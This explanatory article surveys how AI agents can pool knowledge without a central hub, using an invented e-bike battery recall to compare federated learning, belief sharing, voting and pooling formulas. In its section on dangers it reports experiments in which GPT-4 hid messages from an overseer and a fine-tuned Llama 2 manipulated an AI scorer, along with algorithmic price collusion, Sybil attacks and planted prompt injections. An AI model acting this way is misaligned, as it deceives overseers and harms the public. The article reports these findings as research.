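# How AI systems can pool knowledge without central control

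## What it means for AI systems to pool knowledge without a centre

Pooling knowledge means combining what several parties know or believe into one belief or answer, as a jury does. Here the parties are AI agents, which are AI systems, usually language models with memory and tools, that each hold their own information and act on their own turn. An agent "believes" something only in the sense that it would state a certain probability for it. When several agents work on one question, their operators often send all contributions through a hub, a single system or server that combines or checks them. Pooling without a centre removes the hub, so no single system or operator decides what the group believes.

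In an invented example, someone has to decide whether to recall an electric bicycle battery that may be faulty. The manufacturer, a chain of shops, a repair firm and an insurer each run an agent. The manufacturer's agent has factory records, which show a change of cell supplier in March. The shops' agent has records of returns, which rose over the summer, as they do every summer. The repair firm's agent has photographs of nine scorched connectors, and the insurer's agent has six claims for fires that began during overnight charging. Each agent's information is private evidence, meaning that the other agents lack it. No single agent's evidence settles whether the battery is faulty, since cheap chargers could also scorch connectors and start fires. If the serial numbers showed that all nine connectors and all six fires came from bicycles made after March, the new cells would be the obvious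 thing to suspect. But no agent could see this until the serial numbers were combined with the manufacturer's production dates.

### What the agents can share

Agents can pass each other model parameters, probabilities, or evidence and arguments in plain text. These differ in what information they reveal and what information they lose.

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) worked out a practical way for phones to share them and named it federated learning. A server sends the current model to a random selection of phones. Each phone trains the model further on its own data and sends back the result. The server then takes a weighted average, w = Σ (nₖ/n) wₖ, where wₖ is the parameters from phone k, nₖ is the number of training examples on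 that phone, and n is the total. The team called the approach decentralised. The data do stay on the phones, but the server controls the training, and McMahan and colleagues grant that users must still place some trust in it.

The four organisations could train a common fault detector in this way without sharing any files. The resulting model would recognise risky batteries in general, but averaging erases who contributed what and on what grounds, so nobody could trace a verdict back to the connectors. Averaging also requires matching models. When McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 examples, the averaged network performed badly if the two had started from different random values, but better than either one if they had started from the same values. Agents that run on different vendors' models cannot meet that condition. With closed models,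 parameter averaging is impossible anyway, as Yao, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Federation over Text*. Sharing parameters can also expose private data. If a model represents text by simple word counts, the non-zero entries in a phone's update show exactly which words its owner typed.

A probability reveals much less. If the insurer's agent reports a 70% chance of a fault, the other firms learn nothing about any customer, but they also don't learn the reason for the estimate. Friston, Parr and colleagues study this kind of exchange in *Federated inference and belief sharing* (2024), using the example of three birds that watch for predators. Each bird has its own view of the surroundings, and if all three broadcast what they believe, they can reach a shared belief that is more precise than any single bird's. The simulated agents can do this provided they share both a model of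 how the world produces what they observe and a mapping from beliefs to words. On the bicycle, "70% faulty" is misleading if one agent means "fails the factory specification" and another means "catches fire". *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022) makes a similar point with people in a dark room who work out that there is an elephant in it. They can use each other's beliefs only because they are choosing from the same set of hypotheses. Agents can share beliefs in this way without a hub. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (2025), for instance, describes devices that exchange beliefs only with their neighbours and combine them by repeatedly taking geometric means.

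An agent that receives only a probability cannot tell what evidence it rests on. Suppose the manufacturer's and the insurer's agents both start from the same published recall statistics, which put the chance of a fault at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and neither finds anything new. If each treats the other's 20% as new evidence and multiplies the odds, both arrive at 1 to 16, or about 6%. They are now much more confident that the battery is sound, but only because they counted the same statistics twice.

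Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues produced this effect in a simulation in *Belief sharing* (2024). Two agents had to find an object on a map of connected locations and began with a slight belief that it lay in one of two places. The experimenters restricted the agents' movement so that they could not gather evidence about where the object was. The agents still grew more confident, because each kept receiving its own starting belief back from the other. This false confidence disappeared when the agents left out their starting beliefs and shared only likelihoods, meaning how probable their latest observation would be under each hypothesis. The insurer's agent, for example, would report that six such fires are, say, five times more likely if the battery is faulty. Over the full search task, however, agents that shared likelihoods found the object about as often as agents that shared plain beliefs,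 and both did better than agents that did not communicate. Double counting therefore seems to be a risk with certain starting beliefs more than a constant problem. Sharing likelihoods does not prevent it entirely either, because the group still counts a burnt bicycle twice if the shops and the insurer both report it.

Programs exchanged findings in readable form long before federated learning. In the blackboard systems of the 1970s and 1980s, specialist programs read from and wrote to a shared data store called the blackboard. *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) traces their history. In Hearsay-II, a speech recogniser and the first blackboard system, one specialist could post a guess about a syllable and another could use it to propose a word. A control program chose which specialist acted next, so the system had a centre, although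 no specialist handled the whole problem. Language models let programs exchange much more in this way, because agents can now send each other evidence and arguments in ordinary sentences, even when they run on different models.

Text is also the only one of these channels that would solve the bicycle case. The insurer's agent has no production dates, so the serial numbers of the burnt bicycles barely change its probability. No formula can recover the pattern from the four agents' probabilities, because none of them reflects it. But sharing text can disclose claims files and supplier contracts, which the organisations would like to keep to themselves. Text also loses information, because agents summarise. For example, a message that reads "six fires during overnight charging" leaves out the serial numbers.

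### Who controls what

Groups of agents also differ in how they are organised, mainly in who controls membership, the pooling rule (the formula that combines several probabilities or answers into one) and the record of what the agents contributed and concluded. The table lists these arrangements from most to least centralised.

| Arrangement | On the bicycle case | Membership | Pooling rule | Record |
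|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with everything | All four organisations hand their files to one operator, whose model reads them | The operator | No explicit rule: whatever the model does with the files | The operator |
| Hub | Four agents report to a server, run perhaps by a safety regulator | The hub's operator | The hub's operator | The hub's operator |
| Separate answers and a vote | Each agent answers "faulty" or "sound" without seeing the other answers | Whoever calls the vote | Whoever calls the vote, in advance | Whoever counts, though anyone can recount public votes |
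| Peer-to-peer group | The four agents message each other directly, with no hub | The members, by agreement | Each agent for itself, unless they adopt a common rule | Each agent keeps its own, and copies may differ |
| Open network | Any agent may post about the battery, including one that a rival manufacturer runs | Nobody | Each reader, from whatever the network displays | The site's operator, or nobody if there is no single site |

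Voting needs no conversation and little machinery, and it keeps the agents from copying each other. But it also keeps the serial numbers apart from the production dates, so all four agents could reasonably answer "sound" and be wrong. The peer-to-peer group can find the pattern if someone mentions serial numbers, but its members may not reach the same answer. An open network may bring in a fifth party with better evidence than any of the four, such as a fire brigade, but it may also bring in parties with reasons to mislead. Even an open network can be centralised in one respect. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, was widely open to participants, but its operator ran the site.

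### Where a hub remains

Several recent systems are described as "federated" or "decentralised" but still have a centre. *Federation of Agents* (2025), by Giusti, Werner and colleagues at CERN, describes groups of three to five agents that work on the same part of a task. Within each group, the agents work peer to peer. They post drafts, criticise each other's, choose what to adopt by majority or by reputation, and vote on when to stop. An orchestrator called Agent-0 coordinates the groups. It merges the agents' proposals for splitting up the task, assigns agents to the parts, and combines the groups' answers into one, resolving any contradictions. If a group fails to agree in time, Agent-0 reassigns the work or accepts the draft that it scores highest. Afterwards it updates every agent's reputation. Agent-0 therefore makes the final decision in all three columns of the table.

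Giusti and colleagues report a thirteenfold improvement over the best single agent on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult medical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The multiple makes the system look better than it is, because its overall score was only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. That puts the best single agent at about 0.01 and an ensemble without coordination at about 0.02. The system may well rank above the other two, but all three scores are poor. The team also leaves open how to defend the system against Sybil networks, in which one party runs many false identities.

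Federation over Text also keeps a server. Each agent solves its own tasks, reflects on how it did so, and writes short instructions on when and how to reuse the technique. The server groups these notes, merges those that rest on a common principle even if they come from different fields, and sends the resulting library to all agents for the next round. The tasks stay with the agents, so the library would help an agent diagnose batteries but would not record that six of them burned. Yao and colleagues report an average gain of 11.9 percentage points over agents that work alone, with 5.5% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes), not counting those used to build the library.

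On everyday office and research tasks that had not been used to build the library, agents with the merged library succeeded 92.2% of the time. The success rate was 76.9% when agents received everyone's notes unmerged, and 77.4% when each agent's notes were merged separately. Nearly all of the advantage came from merging across agents, which the server did. This is a point in favour of hubs, at least for knowledge about methods, but the comparison doesn't show whether the agents could have done the merging among themselves.

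A hub can also choose which agents learn from each other without seeing what they share. Engineers had already built versions of federated learning without a server, in which devices average their parameters with random neighbours. Random partners are often a poor match, so *Learning to Collaborate* (Singh, Vissol-Gaudin and colleagues, 2026) adds a matchmaker to choose the pairs. One agent answers a common set of prompts and its partner trains on the answers. The agents share answers rather than parameters because answers work between different kinds of model and, by the Fujitsu team's own rating, carry less privacy risk. The matchmaker cannot read the answers. It sees only a profile of each agent, keeps a trust score, and learns from the receivers' feedback which pairings work well. On programming problems, this raised first-attempt success by about half relative to random pairing. The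 matchmaker does not decide what the agents believe, but it can effectively exclude an agent from the group by no longer pairing it.

In *Semantic Fusion*, Zaichyk (2026) goes further and removes the central store, the controller and even direct messages. Each agent holds the slice of a shared memory that concerns it, proposes changes, and checks those that other agents propose. In a simulated search and rescue, 250 agents made over 11,000 such updates and their memories converged. The agents still share an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of thing, relations and constraints that the memory may contain, and an update that does not fit it cannot enter. If the ontology for bicycles lists "cell defect" and "misuse" but has no term for a charger from another maker, no agent can record the charger, however good its evidence. Whoever writes the ontology therefore limits what the group can conclude.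 A false statement can also enter the memory if it breaks no rule, because the check covers only form.

### Accuracy and agreement

Comparing these arrangements requires a measure of how good the pooled belief is. When agents state probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century over how to verify forecasts, and *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) identified agreeing on a scale of goodness as one of the main obstacles. For yes-or-no questions, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better.

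If the repair firm's agent puts the chance of a fault at 80% and a laboratory then finds the fault, the agent's score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the battery is sound, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. An agent that always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so an agent that averages more than 0.25 over many questions does worse than if it had always answered 50%. Squaring the error removes the incentive to exaggerate. An agent with a well-founded belief of 70% can expect a score of 0.21 if it reports 70%, and 0.30 if it reports certainty.

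Agreement among the agents is different from accuracy. Suppose the manufacturer's agent puts the chance that the battery is faulty at 30%, the shops' agent at 40%, the repair firm's at 80% and the insurer's at 70%. If the battery is faulty, their average squared error is 0.245. If they then talk and all defer to the manufacturer's agent because it has the factory records, they agree on 30% and the error doubles to 0.49. Had the battery been sound, the same conversation would have reduced the error from 0.345 to 0.09. The agents can measure their agreement at any time, but they can't measure their accuracy until somebody opens the battery.

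In another simulation, Çatal and colleagues gave four agents the same strong but false belief about where the object was, then let them move freely and exchange beliefs. All four eventually visited the place and observed several times that the object was not there. None could rule the place out, because the messages from the other three outweighed its own observations.

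## The arguments for and against pooling without a centre

The four agents in that simulation had nobody to overrule them. A hub could have told them to trust their own observations, but a hub that shared the false belief could have told them to ignore what they saw. Economists argued about whether a group needs a centre, in connection with factories and raw materials, long before anyone applied the question to AI.

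### Knowledge that nobody can collect

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked whether one authority or many separate people should plan an economy. He thought the answer depended on whether it is easier to bring everything that individuals know to a central authority or to give individuals the extra information they need to fit their plans together. He granted that well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, though somebody still has to choose them. But much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper knows which vessel is sailing half empty, and a manager knows which machine is standing idle. A central authority cannot get such knowledge from statistics, because statisticians lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for the decision. For this reason, and because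 circumstances change daily, Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to decide.

The man on the spot still needs information from elsewhere, and in Hayek's account prices supply it. If a source of tin fails, the price rises and users of tin economise. Hardly any of them know why tin has become scarce, and they don't need to. Thousands of people therefore act on a fact that only a handful know, without anyone ordering them to.

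Language models weaken one part of this argument, because a hub can now use them to read the insurer's claims files directly instead of relying on statistics. But a hub still cannot read what nobody has written down, and its copy of the files may be out of date. Hayek also observed that society can use a person's local knowledge only if that person makes the decision or actively cooperates, and four companies with different interests may not cooperate with a hub.

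Prices are also a poor model for pooling beliefs about causes. The user of tin can ignore the cause of the shortage, but in the bicycle case the aim is to find the cause. If the insurer raised its premium for that bicycle, the shops would learn that something was wrong with it, but not that the trouble began with the cells that arrived in March. Hayek's argument is therefore better support for letting many parties decide than for expecting them to find the cause together.

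### Variety, robustness and privacy

A more recent argument is that intelligence was never the property of a single mind. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who all belong to a research team at Google, expect AI to grow as a city does, through many agents and people who cooperate, compete and disagree. They point out that a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economy those accounts helped to run. Their evidence from AI concerns reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. They say that models such as DeepSeek-R1 simulate debates between perspectives that question and check each other. They attribute the models' advantage on hard problems to these debates, based on experiments in which they deliberately amplified the conversation. Models also debate more when training rewards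 them only for accuracy.

If that is right, disagreement is useful and designers should plan for it, for example by appointing a devil's advocate. But these debates take place inside one model that one company runs. They are evidence that varied perspectives are useful, and a central hub could host those too.

*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, by Friston and co-authors, most of them at the company VERSES, holds that shared intelligence can emerge only from agents with different experiences. It contrasts such agents with the members of an ant colony, which are mostly interchangeable. Each agent would attend to the messages from which it expects to learn most. Every message would state how certain the sender is and where the message comes from. Knowing the origin would help agents notice when their own belief is coming back to them. The paper notes that agents that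 prefer certain partners can form echo chambers, and it counts the loss of diverse perspectives among the outcomes to avoid.

Another argument for pooling without a centre is robustness. If the insurer's agent breaks down, the other three still have their records and can still communicate, whereas a broken hub stops all four. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) mainly catalogues dangers, but it says that designers might make groups more robust than single agents. It also suggests that a decentralised network could watch for attacks and keep a local breach from spreading. But removing the hub removes only one common point of failure. If all four agents run on the same vendor's model, one faulty update can still affect them all.

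The privacy argument applies most clearly between organisations. Inside a single company, a coordinator is easy to accept because one owner already holds the data. Between rivals, Xu (2026) calls the centre "a host no participant will accept" in *Mesh Inference*. In Xu's mathematical model, each agent keeps its parameters and internal state private, and decides which observations to send and which incoming ones to accept. Xu proves that such a group can reach the same answer as a centre that had all the contributions, provided that the accepted messages connect the agents that hold the relevant pieces. The drawback is that the time needed grows with the square of the distance between the group's two most remote members.

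The proof covers a simplified world in which each agent's view is a linear function of the truth and errors follow a bell curve. Outside it, Xu leaves open whether a group would derive a better answer or "a confident error". The privacy guarantee is also limited, because an outsider who collects enough different observations from an agent can reconstruct what it was hiding, using the same mathematics that lets the group recover its joint answer. "The data stay private" therefore means that each agent chooses what to reveal, and it may choose badly. Xu works at a company, SYM.BOT, and the model builds on Xu's own protocol for such groups, so independent checks would be welcome.

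Taken together, the case for pooling without a centre needs four premises:

- Important evidence sits with separate owners who cannot or will not hand all of it to one party.
- The agents can pass on enough of that evidence for others to use it.
- The agents differ enough that one notices what another misses.
- Anyone who wants to control the conclusion finds it harder to control many agents than one hub.

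### The dangers

The dangers described by Hammond and colleagues, and by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) in *Distributional AGI Safety*, together make a serious case against leaving a group of agents without a centre. Still, neither team wants a single system in charge of everything. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, even suggest that a group of agents may be easier to govern than one very capable system, because overseers can regulate messages between agents more easily than thoughts inside a model.

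Agents may make the same mistakes because their developers rely on the same tools, data and underlying models. Suppose all four agents in the bicycle case run on models trained on data in which most battery fires were put down to cheap chargers. If all four then conclude that the charger is at fault, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one agent's opinion.

False claims may also spread faster than anyone can check them. An agent can forward the message "the March cells passed a second test" instantly, while running that test takes a laboratory a week. Whoever discovers the error can correct it in one place if there is a hub, but otherwise the correction has to follow every path the false message took, and some recipients will have paraphrased the message or built further conclusions on it. Hammond and colleagues warn that errors which are harmless in isolation can compound in a network,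 and that the faulty member may be hard to find. An attacker can also shift the blame to somebody else.

Open membership makes manipulation easier. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) predicts that, unless something changes, a vast economy of AI agents will emerge by accident, probably with few barriers between it and the human economy. Nobody in such an economy would vet the agents that join a discussion about a battery, so a rival manufacturer could run fifty agents that all report fires (a Sybil attack). The manufacturer might not need to join the discussion at all. Tomašev and colleagues describe attackers who plant instructions in a web page or a shared database. An agent that retrieves the text may trust it and carry out the instructions, so the attacker needs only one member of the group to read it.

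Suppose the group concludes that the battery is sound, and then a house burns down. Each company can show that its agent reported honestly. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands", in which many agents contribute to a decision and perhaps none of them is fully responsible for it. Testing each agent separately does not solve the problem because, as *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points out, verifying each agent does not by itself assure the safety of the whole system. The owner of the house may have nobody to sue, and nobody can order the group to withdraw its conclusion to prevent another fire.

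Finally, pooling can turn into collusion, which Hammond and colleagues define as cooperation, generally secret, at somebody else's expense. Agents that can exchange serial numbers can also exchange prices, or agree on wording that hides the fires from the bicycles' owners. After German petrol stations began adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets overall. Hammond and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the software had learned to collude, although it set prices and did not exchange beliefs.

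Reading the agents' messages may not reveal collusion. In an experiment the same team describes, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5. The experimenters had told the models to hide something, so the result doesn't show whether they would do so unprompted. Both models are years old, and stronger ones may well do better.

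The case against therefore has its own premises:

- The agents are wrong together often enough that their agreement proves little.
- A false claim travels through the group faster than the members can check it.
- Outsiders can gain influence cheaply, through false identities or planted text.
- People who suffer harm need an identifiable party that can answer for the conclusion and change it.
- The channel that lets agents pool evidence also lets them conspire, and outsiders often cannot tell which they are doing.

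### Two compromises

One compromise keeps a hub but limits it to checking contributions. The hub might confirm who sent a report, reject forgeries and remove duplicates, while the agents keep their evidence and draw their own conclusions. There would also be a place to send corrections. Federation over Text achieved gains by merging notes on a server, which suggests that a hub can be useful without holding everyone's files.

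Checking is harder than it sounds, though. Tomašev and colleagues propose a fee for adding text to a shared database, so that agents do not clog it with repetition. The fee would be high for an entry that is 95% redundant and low for one that is new and verifiable. They acknowledge that redundancy is sometimes desirable. In the bicycle case, a second report of a scorched connector will look almost identical to the first. The hub should discard it if it concerns the same bicycle, but if it concerns another bicycle, it is the evidence that the group needs. The hub can tell the two cases apart by serial number, but not by how similar the texts are.

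Attackers can also target a hub that reads text. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways to manipulate language models. They then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. When told that another language model would score the reviews, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases, and got it to return a score of 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. It never tried this when it expected a human reader. The 4% rate is weak evidence about current models, and the training had exposed the model to such methods. Still, the experiment shows how a contribution can take over the system that is supposed to judge it. Several competing checkers would reduce this danger but would lead to disputes between them.

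The other compromise is to collect separate answers and forbid discussion. This prevents copying, stops agents from passing on a planted falsehood, and gives them fewer opportunities to conspire. But like any plain vote, it leaves the bicycle case unsolved. Nor does it guarantee that the answers are independent, because the agents may have learned the same mistakes in training. Tomašev and colleagues also note that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without communicating, just by watching the market.

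The ban also assumes that copying does harm, which is not always true. *Human collective intelligence as distributed Bayesian inference* (Krafft, Zheng and colleagues, 2016) studied a year of activity by 57,455 people on eToro, a trading platform whose users can automatically copy each other's trades with real money. In the paper's model, a user considers a trader with probability proportional to the trader's current following. The user then follows the trader with probability η if the trader's recent results are good, or 1 − η if they are poor, where η is greater than one half. A trader with popularity p therefore gains the next follower with probability proportional to p × η after good results, or p × (1 − η) after poor ones.

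If η = 0.6, a trader with 80 followers and poor recent results has a weight of 80 × 0.4 = 32, and a trader with 20 followers and good results has a weight of 20 × 0.6 = 12. The second trader attracts 12 of every 44 new followers, or 27%, compared with 20% of existing followers. Popularity stores past evidence, and each new decision adds a little fresh evidence. Krafft and colleagues prove that if everyone in a large population chooses this way, each trader's popularity comes to approximate the probability that the trader is the best one, given everything seen so far.

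The model matched the users' behaviour better than five alternatives did. But in simulations, groups did far worse when their members ignored performance or gave popularity even slightly too much or too little weight. The trading data show how people choose whom to copy, but they do not show that copying made them richer. eToro also publishes every trader's results, whereas each agent in the bicycle case starts with evidence the others cannot see. The study is therefore a good reason to doubt a blanket ban on copying, but it does not show that agents would copy in the right way.

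### Power and responsibility

Better measurements would help settle most of these arguments. They would not settle the argument about power, because dispersing control makes it harder both to abuse power and to hold anyone responsible.

Evans and colleagues put the case for dispersal in constitutional terms: "Power must check power." They argue that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself. A labour ministry's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might examine the risk assessments that a government's AI produces. Each agent needs a defined role, like those of judge, attorney and jury in a courtroom, which stay the same whoever fills them. In the bicycle case, a safety regulator that ran the only hub could hide the finding by itself, whereas without the hub all four companies would have to keep quiet.

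That protection depends on the agents having different interests. The insurer pays for the fires, so it gains if somebody finds the fault, while the manufacturer gains if nobody does. If the manufacturer owned the insurer, four agents would protect the public hardly better than one. How widely a system disperses power therefore depends more on who owns the agents and what their incentives are than on how many agents there are.

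Supporters of a central operator reply that the power to bury a true finding is often also the power to withdraw a false one quickly, and a group without an operator loses both. Tomašev and colleagues look to company law for a remedy. The law can hold a company liable for harm as a single entity without first dividing the blame among its employees, and lawmakers could create something similar for groups of agents. However, a loose group of agents lacks a company's assets, directors and address unless its members provide them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could pay a deposit before they take on high-stakes tasks and forfeit it if they act maliciously or negligently. An independent AI overseer would have to judge whether they had, which would bring back some central authority.

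A more promising reply is for agents to share rules and records without having to believe the same things. Tomašev and colleagues propose several such measures for markets of AI agents. Each agent would have a registered identity that leads back to a legal owner. Every message and decision would go into a log that agents can add to but not delete from. Each entry would include a short code computed from the previous entry, so altering an old entry would break the chain of codes that follows. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop the agents if their activity suddenly escalated.

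With such a log, a court could see that the repair firm's agent sent nine photographs on Monday, and that the manufacturer's agent received them and still reported on Tuesday that the battery was sound. The shops' agent may have read the same photographs, concluded the opposite and advised the shops to stop selling the bicycle. Each company is then responsible for how it acted on what it knew. This works well as long as the companies can act separately. But a recall either happens or doesn't, so someone has to decide for everybody.

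Critics of dispersal can still object that a log detailed enough for a court may expose the claims files the insurer wanted to protect. Defenders of dispersal can object too, because somebody must run the identity register and decide when to trip the circuit breakers. Tomašev and colleagues concede that their framework needs some central enforcement, and that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture it. Evans and colleagues would add more auditors who check each other, but they also ask who audits the auditors, and a longer chain of auditors does not answer that question.

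Suppose a study found that groups without a hub suffered half as many deliberate distortions but left twice as many victims without compensation. Two people could accept both figures and still disagree about whether to have a hub, because one worries more about a corrupt regulator and the other about harm that nobody will put right. They could still find some agreement by treating belief and action separately. The four agents can pool their evidence without a centre even if the law makes the manufacturer responsible for deciding on a recall and answerable for that decision. Naming a responsible party in advance seems wise under any of these arrangements when an action is hard to undo. The manufacturer could still plead that it relied on the group, so the law would also have to define when that excuse is valid.

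### The facts in dispute

The rest of the disagreement comes down to four questions of fact.

A majority vote is more accurate when the agents' errors are independent. If three agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they always fail on the same questions, the vote is right 80% of the time and two of the agents add nothing. The proposal to forbid discussion depends most on independence, because a vote has no other way to improve on its members, while agents that talk can also gain from each other's evidence.

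For evidence to reach the agents that need it, an agent has to recognise that a detail matters, be willing to share it, pass it on intact, and find a recipient that uses it. Hammond and colleagues point out that information is a strategic asset, so the manufacturer's agent has a reason not to mention the change of supplier. If others can verify what an agent discloses, that partly solves the problem, because agents with good news will show their evidence and the others can treat silence as bad news. But this works only if the other agents know that the production dates exist. If most evidence doesn't reach the agents that need it, discussion offers little that a vote doesn't, and a hub that reads all the files has a clear advantage.

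A group of four companies can vet its members, but an open network has to judge strangers by their record. Tomašev and colleagues call for reputation systems that resist Sybil attacks and manipulation, but acknowledge that many of their proposed measures still need development. If a dishonest party can easily build a good record, or destroy someone else's, pooling without a centre may be safe only among invited members.

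The case for a central hub depends partly on whether the group corrects falsehoods without one. In Hayek's tin market, a buyer who misjudges the shortage loses money and so has a reason to reconsider. An agent that repeats a false claim about a battery loses nothing unless somebody checks the claim and remembers who made it. If contrary evidence reliably removes false claims from a group, a hub adds little except the risk that someone will take control of it. If false claims persist after one member has seen that they are wrong, as they did in the simulation with four misled agents, a hub with the authority to withdraw them may be worth the risk that it will abuse that authority.

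## Theory: how conflicting beliefs can be combined

Suppose the four agents in the bicycle case are honest but, after they finish talking, still put the chance of a faulty battery at 30% (manufacturer), 40% (shops), 80% (repair firm) and 70% (insurer). They need a pooling rule to combine these into one number, and in a peer-to-peer group they reach the same number only if they use the same rule on the same reports. Statisticians studied such rules long before language models existed. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) critiques the earlier work and includes an annotated bibliography.

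### Three formulas

The simplest rule is the linear average, p = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, where pᵢ is the probability that agent i reports and wᵢ is that agent's weight. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. With equal weights, the four reports give 55%.

The logarithmic average combines the agents' odds by averaging their logarithms. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 80% means odds of 4 (four to one) and 50% means odds of 1. The combined odds are O = O₁^w₁ × … × Oₙ^wₙ, where Oᵢ is the odds from agent i and wᵢ is that agent's weight. With equal weights, the four reports give 56%. If there are more than two hypotheses, the rule takes the geometric mean of the agents' probabilities for each one and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

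Bayesian pooling needs one more number, the prior. This is the probability that the agents would state from their shared information alone, before they looked at their private evidence. By Bayes' theorem, an agent's odds are the prior odds multiplied by the strength of its evidence, meaning how many times more probable that evidence is if the battery is faulty than if it is sound. Multiplying the odds from n agents combines all their evidence but counts the prior n times. Dividing by the prior odds n − 1 times corrects this:

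O = (O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₙ) / O₀ⁿ⁻¹

If the agents start from recall statistics that put the chance of a fault at 20%, this formula gives 99.4%. The result is far above the averages of about 55% because all four agents, even the manufacturer's, ended up above 20%, which means each found some evidence of a fault. If the prior had been 50%, the same four beliefs would mean that two agents had found evidence of a fault and two had found evidence against one, and the formula would give 73%.

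### What three reports of 70% mean

The rules differ most clearly when the agents agree. Suppose three agents start from 50% and each reports 70%, or odds of 7/3. Both averages give 70%. If the agents' evidence is independent, Bayesian pooling gives odds of (7/3)³, or about 12.7, which is a probability of about 93%. If all three read the same source, they share one piece of evidence, so the answer is 70%. If two read the same source and the third read another, the odds are (7/3)² and the answer is about 84%. The reports are the same in all three cases, so it is impossible to tell from them alone which answer is right.

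The agents' current probabilities also don't show what prior they started from, and the group's belief should depend on it. *Bayesian Group Belief* (Dietrich, 2010) gives a similar example in which three agents with independent evidence each now think a hypothesis is 70% likely. If they started from 70%, their evidence was neutral and the group should stay at 70%. If they started from 90%, each found evidence against the hypothesis, and the group should fall to about 14%.

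Adjusting the weights does not help, because every weighted average of three 70s is 70. Weights are also hard to justify. Dietrich quotes Genest and Zidek's remark that weights discriminate between experts only in "vague, somewhat ill defined ways". An operator can estimate weights from past results, but cannot tell from a good record whether two agents have read the same file today.

Dietrich's formula lets a group combine private evidence without reading it. Each agent reports only its probability before and after seeing its evidence, so organisations can keep their files private. The agents may start from different priors, in which case the formula multiplies a group prior by each agent's ratio of final to initial probability. The group then has to choose its prior. Dietrich suggests a neutral prior, one chosen by an appointed person, or an average of the agents' own priors. The average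 best suits a group without a centre, and averaging is easier to defend here because the priors all rest on the same shared information.

The formula also requires the pieces of evidence to be independent once the truth about the hypothesis is fixed. It allows scorched connectors and fires to occur together because a faulty battery causes both. However, once it is known whether the battery is faulty, learning about the connectors must not change the probability of fires. The assumption fails if the repair firm and the insurer are describing the same burnt bicycle. Dietrich and List (2014) note in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that when some agents share evidence that others lack, neither averaging nor multiplying is right. The correct rule then depends on which agents share which evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar model forecasters whose sources partly overlap in *Modeling Probability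 Forecasts via Information Diversity*.

Conversation makes pooling beliefs harder because it turns private evidence into shared evidence. If the three agents with independent evidence tell each other everything, each should move from 70% to 93%. Someone who then pools their new reports as if they were still independent gets 99.95%. Çatal and colleagues produced this double counting in their simulation, and it can happen even when the agents are honest. To avoid it, the group must either pool the reports from before the conversation or track where each piece of evidence came from.

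### What each rule keeps and gives up

No rule suits every case, so theorists choose between rules by listing properties a good one should have and proving which rules have them.

| Rule | Three reports of 70%, prior 50% | What it keeps | What it gives up | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear average | 70% | Unanimous opinions; the same answer however finely one divides the alternatives | The same answer whether shared news arrives before or after pooling | The group wants a fair compromise |
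| Logarithmic average | 70% | Unanimous opinions; the same answer whether shared news arrives before or after pooling | The same answer however finely one divides the alternatives | The agents interpret the same evidence differently |
| Corrected Bayesian pooling | 93% | The full strength of each agent's private evidence | Unanimous opinions; the same answer however finely one divides the alternatives | The agents have independent evidence and know the prior |

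Dietrich and List credit Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) with a theorem that supports linear averaging. If there are more than two possible states of the world, only linear averages satisfy two conditions. The first is that the group's probability for a claim depends only on the agents' probabilities for that claim. The second is that the group adopts any opinion that all its members share. McConway also showed that the first condition is equivalent to requiring that adding or removing other claims never changes the result, so nobody can shift the group's probability of a cell defect by adding claims about chargers to the agenda.

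The logarithmic average lacks this protection. Suppose two agents both give a 50% chance that the cells caused the fires. One puts chargers at 49% and misuse at 1%, and the other puts chargers at 1% and misuse at 49%. If the only options are "cells" and "something else", the logarithmic average for the cells is 50%. If the list separates chargers from misuse, it rises to 78%, because a geometric mean gives little weight to any alternative that one agent considers very unlikely. The linear average is 50% either way. In Zaichyk's system, agents can record only what a shared ontology allows, so whoever wrote the ontology could shift a logarithmic average in this way without changing any evidence.

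But ignoring the other claims discards evidence about who is reliable. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives the example of a man who asks two political scientists whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and also whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. A professor who takes the extraterrestrial idea seriously is a poor guide to where Nixon lives. The paper points out that a linear average with fixed weights cannot use this clue when it pools the answers about where he lives.

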